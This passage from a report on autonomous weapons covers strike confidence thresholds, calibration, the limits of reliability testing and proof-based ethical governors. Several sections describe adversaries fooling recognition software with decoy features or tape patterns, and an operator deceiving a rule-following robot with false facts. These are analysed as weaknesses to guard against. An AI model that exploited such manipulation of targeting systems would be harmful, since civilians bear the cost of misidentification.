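If the threshold depends only on weighing harms and M is four times W, it falls to 20%, so a soldier could deliberately kill someone who is 80% likely to be a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argued that this is a fatal defect in the balancing approach that leading states and scholars had adopted, because the approach ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

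Haque would also set a minimum level of certainty. Whatever the military gain, soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. In the later Just Security article, Haque described this minimum as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. The required certainty rises above that minimum as the potential harm from a mistake increases. For the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque would almost always require conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

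*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a floor but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence instead of reasonable belief, partly because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. This standard suits machines better, since it is unclear what it would mean for a drone to believe something reasonably. The paper also objects to counting the difference between killing and letting die a second time once the floor is met. It argues that the difference deserves little weight at that point anyway, because soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

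The philosopher Seth Lazar is sceptical of any threshold. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he considers a fixed standard for killing modelled on the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. He prefers to weight each moral reason by the probability that it applies. A reason not to kill can weigh more than a reason to save, so this method does not simply count lives.

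Part of the case for this approach comes from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Underwood applies to combat in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019). Floodwater threatens 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Closing the first gate saves everyone if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. The second gate does the reverse, and the third saves 90 either way. The third gate is plainly the right choice, even though rescuers who knew where the miners were would never choose it. Similarly, a drone can be right to keep watching a figure it can't clearly identify, although with full information it would have either attacked or flown on.

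Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* offers two arguments against giving special weight to particular probabilities, such as Haque's 50:50 line. The first is that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a drone may ignore any possibility below 1%. It could not ignore a 3% chance that a figure is a civilian. But if that 3% were split into a 0.75% chance each that the figure is a farmer, a shepherd, a medic or a child, the drone could ignore all four.

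This objection works well against a rule for ignoring small risks. It works less well against Haque, because the law divides the possibilities only by whether the person is a lawful target, and so puts every kind of civilian in the same group.

Lazar's second, stronger argument is that changing the values can achieve anything a threshold can. Lazar thinks that killing an innocent person is worse the likelier it seemed beforehand that the victim was innocent, because taking the greater risk shows more disrespect. W therefore rises with doubt. Suppose M starts at four times W, but W becomes eight times larger whenever the target is more likely than not to be a civilian. W is then twice M, so the soldier would have to be more than 67% sure. Since the soldier is less than 50% sure in all such cases, Lazar's method forbids the same killings as a 50% floor would.

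The two views still disagree when the stakes are enormous. If M is 100 times the original W, the threshold is only about 7%, even with the enlarged W. Lazar's method could then permit killing a person who is probably a civilian, while Haque's floor would not. Lazar could raise W again, but someone has to choose by how much.

The floor seems the better choice for a machine. The people who estimate M are usually the ones who want to attack, and if they exaggerate it, a sliding threshold can drop to almost nothing. A floor limits the damage from a bad estimate. It will occasionally forbid a strike that would have saved many lives, but a commander convinced of such a case could make the decision personally rather than have the exception programmed into every drone.

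A more basic objection is that lives and military advantage can't be put on one scale, so W and M are fictions. Lazar replies that if killing an innocent person could not be compared with a military goal, neither could a one-in-a-million risk of doing so, and no one could choose rationally between options that carried such a risk. The numbers only need to express a comparison, and a rough one is often enough. Someone who thinks W is between 20 and 50 times M can conclude that 80% confidence is too low.

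### Risk to soldiers

If holding fire could get soldiers killed, M rises and the threshold falls. The British and French reading of the law allows for this. Haque allows it only within limits, arguing that soldiers must either accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. Once they reach that certainty, they must still take further precautions unless these would endanger them substantially more than they would protect civilians.

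Arkin's point that a robot need not protect itself can raise the threshold. If W is 9 and holding fire against an unidentified figure puts a patrol at risk with a loss of 3, the threshold is 75%. If only a cheap robot is at risk, with a loss of 0.1, the threshold is about 99%. An army that replaces the patrol with a robot but keeps the patrol's rules of engagement is therefore using too low a threshold. The robot's threshold should be lower than 99% only if the figure, once spared, would go on to threaten people elsewhere.

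### Why a program's score is not target confidence

Recognition software usually gives each object a score, such as 0.95 for "enemy soldier". That score is a valid value for p in the formula only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the objects it scores at 0.95 for "enemy soldier" are enemy soldiers.

A drone's confidence scores can become miscalibrated when conditions change. Suppose they are accurate on a test range, but in a dusty town only 80% of the objects scored above 90% are soldiers. If striking a wrong target (W) is nine times as bad as missing a soldier (M), the threshold for striking is 90%, so the drone would strike these objects. Each strike would have an expected loss of 1.8M, compared with 0.8M for holding fire.

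Even if its sensors work as well as before, a program will be wrong about more of the people it flags as fighters when it is used somewhere with a higher proportion of civilians. If a program flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians, then 95% of the people it flags in a test set with equal numbers of each will be fighters. In a town where one adult in 100 is a fighter, the same program will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians out of every 10,000 adults, so only 16% of the people it flags will be fighters.

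Maven's accuracy roughly halved in poor visibility. If its confidence scores did not fall too, they far overstated how likely it was to be right. Civilian image classifiers commonly show such overconfidence when tested on blurred or foggy pictures, with scores falling by less than accuracy does.

An enemy can also exploit the scores. They are calibrated on average over the objects a program normally encounters, so they can mislead when an enemy chooses the objects. Someone who learns which features produce a score of 0.99 can put them on a decoy or a civilian bus. Better sensors may not solve this. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) points out that countermeasures to new surveillance technology, some of them quite simple, develop alongside it.

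Finally, the score may measure only how likely a figure is to be an enemy soldier, but a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is not a lawful target. If the program is 99% sure that a figure is a soldier, and nine in ten soldiers in that situation are still fighting, the chance that the figure may lawfully be attacked is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, which is below a 90% threshold. A program that has never learned to recognise surrender can't estimate the second probability, however good its camera is.

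An army can correct its confidence scores only if it finds out which strikes were wrong. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, Just Security reports. Some of those civilians were bystanders near a real target, so the figure doesn't measure how often the coalition hit the wrong target. But software calibrated on records that miss so many civilian deaths would be badly overconfident.

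### When the strikes run into thousands

Suppose a system is properly calibrated and never strikes below 90% confidence, because the harm of striking a wrong target (W) is 9 times the harm of sparing a right one (M). If it makes 1,000 strikes exactly at that threshold, about 100 hit wrong targets and cause harm equal to 900M. The other 900 avert harm equal to 900M. The campaign has killed many people for no net benefit, because the threshold is defined as the confidence at which striking and sparing are equally bad. A campaign does good only to the extent that the system's confidence in its strikes is well above the threshold.

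Even then, the total may be unacceptable. At an average confidence of 95%, the same campaign would come out 500M ahead but still strike 50 wrong targets. Someone who accepts the values of W and M can't object to that total alone, because 1,000 justified gambles add up to a justified total. Better objections are that the gambles are linked or that W and M change.

Lazar imagines a villain who will either toss a coin, killing Alf and Betty on heads and nobody on tails, or roll a die, killing Alf on an even number and Betty on an odd one. Each option kills one person on average, but only the coin can kill both. Lazar suggests that people should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad. Strikes that rely on one program are like the coin, because a single calibration error affects all of them. Checking each strike against the confidence threshold cannot reveal such an error, since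 every score will look acceptable.

W and M can also change during a campaign. Strikes usually gain less as the enemy weakens, so M falls. W may rise if each additional civilian death does more than the last to widen the war. A threshold set on the first day will then be too low by the end of the campaign.

The same civilians may also face the risk repeatedly. If a program assesses a shopkeeper every day, and each assessment carries an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a wrongful strike, the shopkeeper has a 31% chance of being struck within a year. Real assessments are not fully independent, because a program that recognises the shopkeeper as a civilian today will probably do so tomorrow. Still, an army could report that 95% of its strikes hit lawful targets while people in one district lived with a cumulative risk that nobody had calculated. Lazar notes that a sequence of choices can carry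 a different risk from each choice considered alone, and thinks moral philosophy still needs a theory for such cases.

An army can partly address this problem by limiting the expected number of wrong strikes across a whole campaign, as well as setting a minimum confidence for each strike. If it will tolerate an average of no more than ten wrong strikes in 1,000, its strikes must average 99% confidence, even if 90% would be enough for any one of them. Commanders may object that such a limit could forbid a well-founded strike in the last week because of mistakes in the first, which would be unfair to the soldiers who need that strike. This objection is reasonable if the earlier mistakes were bad luck. But if there were far more wrong strikes than the confidence scores predicted, it is more likely that the scores are too high, and the army should stop relying on them until it knows why.

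## What testing can and cannot show

An army can use trials to check whether a system meets a limit, such as one failure in a million missions, only if it can run enough of them. Counting failures over many trials works well when failures are common, but a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials to check. For the gravest failures, the number of trials needed soon exceeds what any army could run.

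### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely when p is high, so statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

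p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, an army that has flown a drone 300 times without a failure can be 95% confident that the drone fails less than once in 100 flights. The table shows what stricter claims require.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
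| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

One failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the claim of one in a million would take 4.7 million trials. A system also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

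A test's 95% confidence is easily mistaken for the probability that the system is good enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an army tests 100 drone designs, of which ten practically never fail and 90 fail on average once in 100 flights. All ten good designs will complete 300 flights without failure, but so will about four of the bad ones. Roughly 30% of the designs that pass are therefore bad, although each passed at 95% confidence.

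The trials must also be independent. If all the drones share a fault that appears only in certain weather, a thousand flights on the same morning count as roughly one trial. At one independent trial a day, three million trials would take about 8,200 years.

### What a software update does to the record

The rule assumes that every trial runs the same software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

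If an army tests a drone 100 times a day and updates its software every month, each version completes about 3,000 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, the results support only the claim that the drone fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. Engineers can sometimes argue that an update does not change the targeting program, so the old trials still count. That argument is reasonable for a change to menu colours, but it is riskier when the parts of a program interact, as they did in the CrowdStrike crash.

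Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures for a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

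### The limits that engineers described in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability, they found that

chance of t more clean hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is only a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. The chance of a failure during the next ten-hour mission is about 1%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to watch a billion clean hours first.

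Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testers with 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for their first failure, and one failure is far too few to estimate a rate. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Drones are cheap enough for an army to test 10,000, but the test would still take too long.

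Neither paper shows that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini noted that American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But they argued that engineers could establish such reliability only after many copies had been in use for a long time. This is a serious problem for a weapon, because the army wants to know how reliable it is before using it.

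### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

Self-driving cars offer the best test of this pessimism, because companies have driven them very long distances on public roads. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to these cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

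It takes far longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If the rate were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles.

Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Their successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would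 normally report to the police.

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, and it fits what Kalra and Paddock expected, since injuries are common enough to count. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to an Arizona news article, *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Even if that were the only death in all 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the 2013 average for human drivers, though the comparison is rough because that average includes motorways.

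The record also applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how its cars operate around construction sites.

### Why armies cannot gather such a record

A driverless car does the same job during testing as it does afterwards. A weapon can fly, navigate and follow a dummy target in peacetime, but it attacks real enemies among real civilians only in war. Most attack drones also destroy themselves when they strike, so no single drone builds up a record over many attacks. An army can combine the records of many identical drones, but only while their software stays the same.

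The larger difficulty is finding out when something has gone wrong. A car crash is usually obvious, and American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If a drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, it may record a successful attack, and the army may never send anyone to check. The American-led coalition's records of its airstrikes in northern Iraq missed most of the strikes that killed civilians.

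If investigators discover only one wrongful strike in 30, the upper limit given by the rule of three becomes 30 times higher. A record of 3,000 strikes with no known failure then supports the claim that at most about one strike in 33 is wrongful, rather than one in 1,000. Ukraine and Russia launch enough drones to produce enormous records of what the drones hit, but investigators must separately establish whether each target was lawful, often in territory the enemy controls.

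### Adding earlier evidence to the trials

If trials alone cannot support a strict claim, engineers can combine them with what they already know. They may be able to prove formally that a simple part of the system works as specified, such as a switch that blocks firing outside a set area. Earlier versions may also have good records. In the standard Bayesian approach, an assessor uses this evidence to estimate the probability that the system is good enough, then raises the estimate as the system completes more trials without failure.

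The assessor has to describe that starting belief in far more detail than the evidence justifies. Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as being 80% sure that the system fails less than once in 10 million trials. The method then calculates the least favourable result across all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement. If the trials produce no failures, the worst case puts the remaining 20% on the system only just missing the required limit, because trials are least likely to reveal such a small shortfall.

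This method can considerably reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that its system fails less than once in a million trials. If it starts out 80% sure that the system meets a stricter limit of one failure in 10 million, it needs about 1.7 million trials without a failure. If it starts out 90% sure, it needs about 830,000. If it starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 3.3 million, so the method saves no trials compared with the rule of three.

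Most of the final confidence therefore comes from what the army believed before the trials, and the army would need a good reason to start with 90% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on each of n earlier products. An observer who knew nothing else should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would justify 90%, but only if somebody had established that all eight products met a similarly strict target, which raises the original problem again. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

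Evidence from one setting can also count towards another, but it counts for much less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and must now drive in the same city in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually made almost no difference.

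Even this exchange rate depended on being 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. The same reasoning could help an army justify moving a drone from a city to the open sea, where there are fewer people to mistake for fighters. But it gives very little support for the move armies most need to justify, from a test range to a battlefield, because they have good reason to believe the battlefield is more dangerous.

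### How war breaks the assumptions

Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must match the real mix of inputs, and that engineers could not predict reliability in one environment from reliability in another. On a test range, testers know where the targets are, the weather is usually good enough to fly, and the civilians are mannequins or actors. A city under attack has smoke, rubble, crowds running in unexpected directions and soldiers who have taken off their uniforms. Nobody knows before the war begins what mix of these conditions the tests should reproduce.

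An enemy can deliberately make a fault far more common in battle than it was in testing. Suppose a certain pattern of tape on a roof made a drone mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the drone would meet this pattern by chance once in 10 million missions. Three million random trials would have a 74% chance of missing the fault. An enemy who discovered it could put the tape on every bus in a city, and the drone would then misidentify almost every bus it saw. Hiring people to search for such weaknesses is well worth doing, but a failed search shows only that they did not find one in the time they had.

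Some failures are also too dangerous to stage. Testers cannot fire a live weapon near a real school to find out whether it stops, or give a nuclear power a false warning to see how its leaders react. Testing for mass fratricide would require placing large numbers of armed weapons within reach of friendly troops. An army can test parts of these events separately, such as whether a drone obeys a stop command or recognises a school in a photograph. It then has to assume the parts will behave the same way when combined.

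### What simulation adds

Simulation avoids most of the danger and much of the delay. Butler and Finelli showed that the delay can be far shorter for programs that act rarely. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait for a failure falls to about 16 months. That is encouraging for weapons that make only a few attack decisions on each flight. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program.

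Simulators can also focus on difficult situations. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic environment in which researchers tested Autoware Universe, a driving program. After about 6,000 test runs, they estimated that the program crashed once every 240 miles, around 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. They learned that it was too dangerous for the road without putting anyone at risk.

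The simulation gave the program perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it tested how the program planned its movements, not whether it could detect what was around it. A similar test of an autonomous weapon would leave out much of the problem, because a drone can easily avoid shooting civilians if it is told correctly who they are.

More realistic simulators generate camera images as well, but they still depend on what their designers include. If a situation arises on one real mission in 10,000 but never in the simulator, a weapon that always fails in that situation could complete billions of simulated missions without a fault and still have a real failure rate of at least one in 10,000.

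Engineers can check a simulator against reality when failures are frequent. For example, a car that crashes every 240 miles in simulation should also do badly within days on a closed track. Engineers cannot check a predicted failure rate of one in a billion this way, because the real trials would take too long. Simulation is therefore much better at showing that a weapon is unsafe than that it is safe.

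### Drone boats and a destroyed truck

Recent military tests have mostly exposed more basic problems. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers recovered the captain safely.

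A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that steered them. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

These accidents were failures of control. Neither boat mistook a fishing vessel for a warship, and the accidents don't show how often such a mistake would happen. Testers can find stalls and sudden acceleration on an empty stretch of sea, and engineers can often fix them. Testing a weapon's judgement is harder because the test must include realistic people and objects that the weapon could misidentify. A navy could fix every stall without learning whether its boats can tell a smuggler from a refugee. Control failures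 still matter for large-scale harm because a boat that fails to respond to steering commands might also fail to respond to an order to stop.

Figures on judgement are scarcer. Testing a program on a few hundred pictures can show that it is wrong about four times in ten, as Maven was in the Pentagon's data, but cannot show that a later version is wrong only once in 10,000 pictures.

A successful demonstration shows that a system can work, but it is weak evidence of reliability. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a test in California by Scout AI, an American startup. A large AI model planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones. The system found an unarmed truck, and one drone destroyed it without human intervention during the attack. With one success in one trial, the 95% upper confidence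 bound on the failure rate is still 95%. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

### Who checks the tests

The United States now has fewer people to examine such results. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo cutting the Pentagon's operational test office to 46 staff, about half its previous number. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them independently of the people buying the weapons. Hegseth argued that many of its functions were redundant.

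The cut to the testing office makes little difference to finding the rarest failures, because even a fully staffed office could not have arranged three million trials. It matters more for the modest evidence that armies can obtain. Someone other than the buyers, who have an incentive not to ask, has to check whether the test range resembled the expected battlefield, whether testers left out the difficult cases and whether an update has made the results obsolete. Someone also has to make commanders act on bad results, since the US Army took the Patriot missile system to war in 2003 with a weakness that exercises had already revealed.

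### Is limited use in combat a fair test?

Supporters of early use can reply that only actual combat can show how these weapons perform in war. An army could send a few drones against isolated targets, study the results and expand their use if all goes well. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for self-driving cars because they thought it might be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public began using them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version, in which a company keeps the risk low at first, when it has the least evidence, and expands its fleet in stages as safe operation strengthens its predictions.

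This is a good argument for starting small, which is better than sending a thousand drones on the first night. But the harm from such a trial depends heavily on whether the army notices its mistakes. If the army discovers every wrongful strike and stops after the first, the trial causes at most one. If it discovers only one in 30, the trial will cause about 30 on average before the army stops it. This average does not depend on the failure rate. A more reliable drone takes longer to reach the first discovered failure, but on average it makes just as many undiscovered ones on the way, unless the army ends the trial first.

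A small trial can also miss the failures that affect the most people. Testing ten drones over an empty field will not reveal a fault that appears only when hundreds share a radio channel over a city. An army has to take a new risk each time it expands the fleet or moves it closer to civilians, and earlier results are weaker evidence that the step is safe than they seem.

When an army tests autonomous robots in combat, civilians near the targets bear most of the risk. They did not agree to it. Pedestrians did not agree to share the road with driverless cars either, but they can complain to a regulator or sue the company, and they may benefit from safer streets. Kalra and Paddock wanted developers, insurers, governments and consumers to share liability during pilot projects for driverless cars. A family in an enemy town usually has no comparable protection, and the army may never learn that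 its test has killed one of them. An army that treats combat as a test should therefore investigate every strike before moving the robots from nearly empty places to towns.

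## Proving that an action is permitted

Nobody can run enough trials to show that a weapon fails less than once in a billion missions. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues proposed basing confidence on proof instead. A robot would perform an action only if it could first prove, from an ethical code chosen by people, that the action is permissible.

A program that has succeeded in every trial may still fail on the next case. A valid proof offers a stronger basis for trust because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, however rare the situation. This advantage depends on the premises being true.

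### How the method works

People first choose the ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues did not favor any one ethical theory and would let overseers combine them, for example by weighing costs and benefits when deciding painkiller doses but following strict duties on mercy killing. A code for war would forbid harming non-combatants, except perhaps in very special cases.

Engineers then translate the code into a deontic logic, a formal logic of what is permitted, obligatory and forbidden. They add general truths, such as how moments in time are ordered, and facts about the setting, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to prove that a proposed action is permissible. If the prover cannot settle whether it is, the robot stops and consults people, who can use software to examine the reasoning themselves.

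The proofs are meant to show that robots take only permissible actions and perform the obligatory ones. The second condition matters because a robot that did nothing would often satisfy the first.

### Two robots in intensive care

The paper's example is set in a hospital in 2020, then still in the future. One robot cares for a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and it could end the life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. Another cares for a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug, and it could delay the drug to save money. The overseers have four candidate codes, which this report gives plain names.

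| Code | Rule on life support | Rule on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | End it | None |
| Harsher | End it | Delay it |
| Kind | None | Do not delay it |
| Kinder | Do not end it | Do not delay it |

For each code, the prover checks whether the best outcome must follow from it, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. Only the kinder code guarantees this outcome. The kind code requires nothing bad, but it has no rule on life support, so it doesn't guarantee that the first robot will leave the first patient's life support on.

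The example shows that overseers can compare codes before installing one. It is a weak test of a robot's judgement, because the winning code contains both right answers and the robots are assumed to do whatever it requires. The robots also never have to work out which patient is on life support.

### An ambulance on the battlefield

A made-up case from war shows how much depends on such facts. Suppose a drone has three rules:

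1. Every ambulance is protected.
2. Attacking anything protected is forbidden.
3. Attacking an enemy army vehicle that is not an ambulance is permitted.

It also has two facts about a vehicle ahead, that it belongs to the enemy army and that it is an ambulance. The proof takes two steps. The vehicle is an ambulance, so rule 1 protects it. Because it is protected, rule 2 forbids attacking it.

Now suppose mud covers the red cross, and the drone's software wrongly records that the vehicle is not an ambulance. The software can then use rule 3 to prove that attacking the vehicle is permitted, because its records show that the vehicle belongs to the enemy army and is not an ambulance. This proof is as valid as the first, and a program that checks proofs would accept both.

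A missing fact is less dangerous than a false one if the designers require positive evidence that a vehicle is not an ambulance. If the software then records nothing about whether the vehicle is an ambulance, the prover cannot use rule 3, so the drone holds fire. Many databases treat whatever they do not list as false, and a drone that did the same would conclude that the vehicle is not an ambulance and attack.

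### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin wants robots to behave better than soldiers but does not require perfection. He and two colleagues built a narrower system, called an ethical governor, that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons and checks only proposed attacks.

When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of bans. Bans from the law of war apply to every mission, and changing them requires two keys. Operators load further bans from the rules of engagement for each mission. If no ban applies, the governor still holds fire unless the rules of engagement require an attack. If they do, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.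 If even the best option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

The team tested the governor in simulation, on a drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and allowed the attack from one that spared both, though the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

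These tests showed that a computer can apply such rules and block attacks that the control software would otherwise make. They did not show that a drone can recognise a funeral, because the researchers assumed accurate identification would be possible. The researchers also invented the weapons data and the limits on civilian harm.

Arkin also proposed letting an operator override the governor under their own name. According to the technology writer Hyman, a message would then go to military lawyers for review. Arkin told Hyman that nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether the Pentagon meant to use the system.

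### Writing proportionality as a rule

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics site, that the logic does not have to be deep because it is "so explicit in many cases". His claim is reasonable for bans on attacking hospitals or firing outside a set zone, although a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack. It is much less reasonable for proportionality, because the law has no formula for when civilian harm is "excessive".

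Armies sometimes use numerical thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes one from an American military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. A computer can easily check whether expected deaths exceed such a threshold. The threshold is useful as a cap, but it is not the legal test. A fixed threshold of ten would allow an attack expected to kill ten civilians in order to kill one army cook, but forbid an attack expected to kill 11 in order to stop a missile aimed at a city.

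Arkin's governor comes closer to the test by varying the limit on collateral damage with the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. It allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and even a high amount at level 5. The computer can apply these limits perfectly, but whoever rates the target has already done most of the weighing. A commander who rates too many targets at 5 removes the limit on civilian deaths for all of them, apart from the absolute bans.

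Researchers still disagree about whether machines could do the weighing. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that this depends on the situation and will usually involve some human control, while *Warfare* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether machines will ever satisfy the legal principles. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme that would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person and check its actions in real time against legal documents that a computer can evaluate, including military mission plans. They list drafting among the scheme's limits.

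A rule can be stricter than the law, as long as everything it permits is lawful. An army could allow a drone to attack only tanks, in a named stretch of desert, when no other vehicle or person is within 300 metres. The drone would pass up many lawful attacks, and someone would have to check that the rule is stricter than the law, but the drone would never have to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. This seems the most promising way to write a code for a weapon. It works poorly in a city, where a rule this strict would forbid nearly every attack.

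### False facts

Briggs argued in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect ethical reasoner fails if it receives the wrong inputs. In the paper's thought experiment, a robot's only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. The operator then tells it to drive straight ahead, and it drives into the tower because nobody has programmed it to work out where "straight ahead" leads.

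After the designers fix this, the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. When the robot learns to trust its sensors, the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. Finally, the designers make the robot distrust anyone who gives a forbidden order. But it then becomes useless to honest people, because it also stops listening to an operator who merely forgot which tower was which.

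If a robot with one rule and a few towers is this easy to fool, a weapon facing a determined enemy is at serious risk of being fooled too. A prover can also reach a wrong conclusion without anyone lying to it. If one had taken the outdated database entry for the school in Minab as fact, it could have derived that the strike was permitted.

Errors in the facts behind a proof also add up. Suppose each proof relies on five facts, and each fact is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right in only about 95% of cases, so about one proof in 20 relies on at least one false fact. Not every false fact leads to a wrongful attack, but even with flawless logic, such a system would fail far more often than one time in a million.

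Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) later worked on robots that receive conflicting reports. Their paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, describes a hypothetical NATO squad deciding whether to destroy an old hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. A high-flying drone detects nobody inside. A low-flying drone has a bug and reports that someone is both inside and not inside. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar then detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. The squad repairs the low-flying drone, which looks through a window and sees two civilians with a car engine.

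A program weighs these reports and correctly concludes that destroying the building is not permissible, but partly for the wrong reason. The program treats a claim as more reasonable, other things being equal, when more sources support it. Both drones counted against the strike, one because it detected civilians and the other because it wrongly reported that the building was empty. Without the mistaken report, the count would have been one against one. If the squad had used two more radars with the same weakness, the majority could have supported the strike, which would have killed the civilians.

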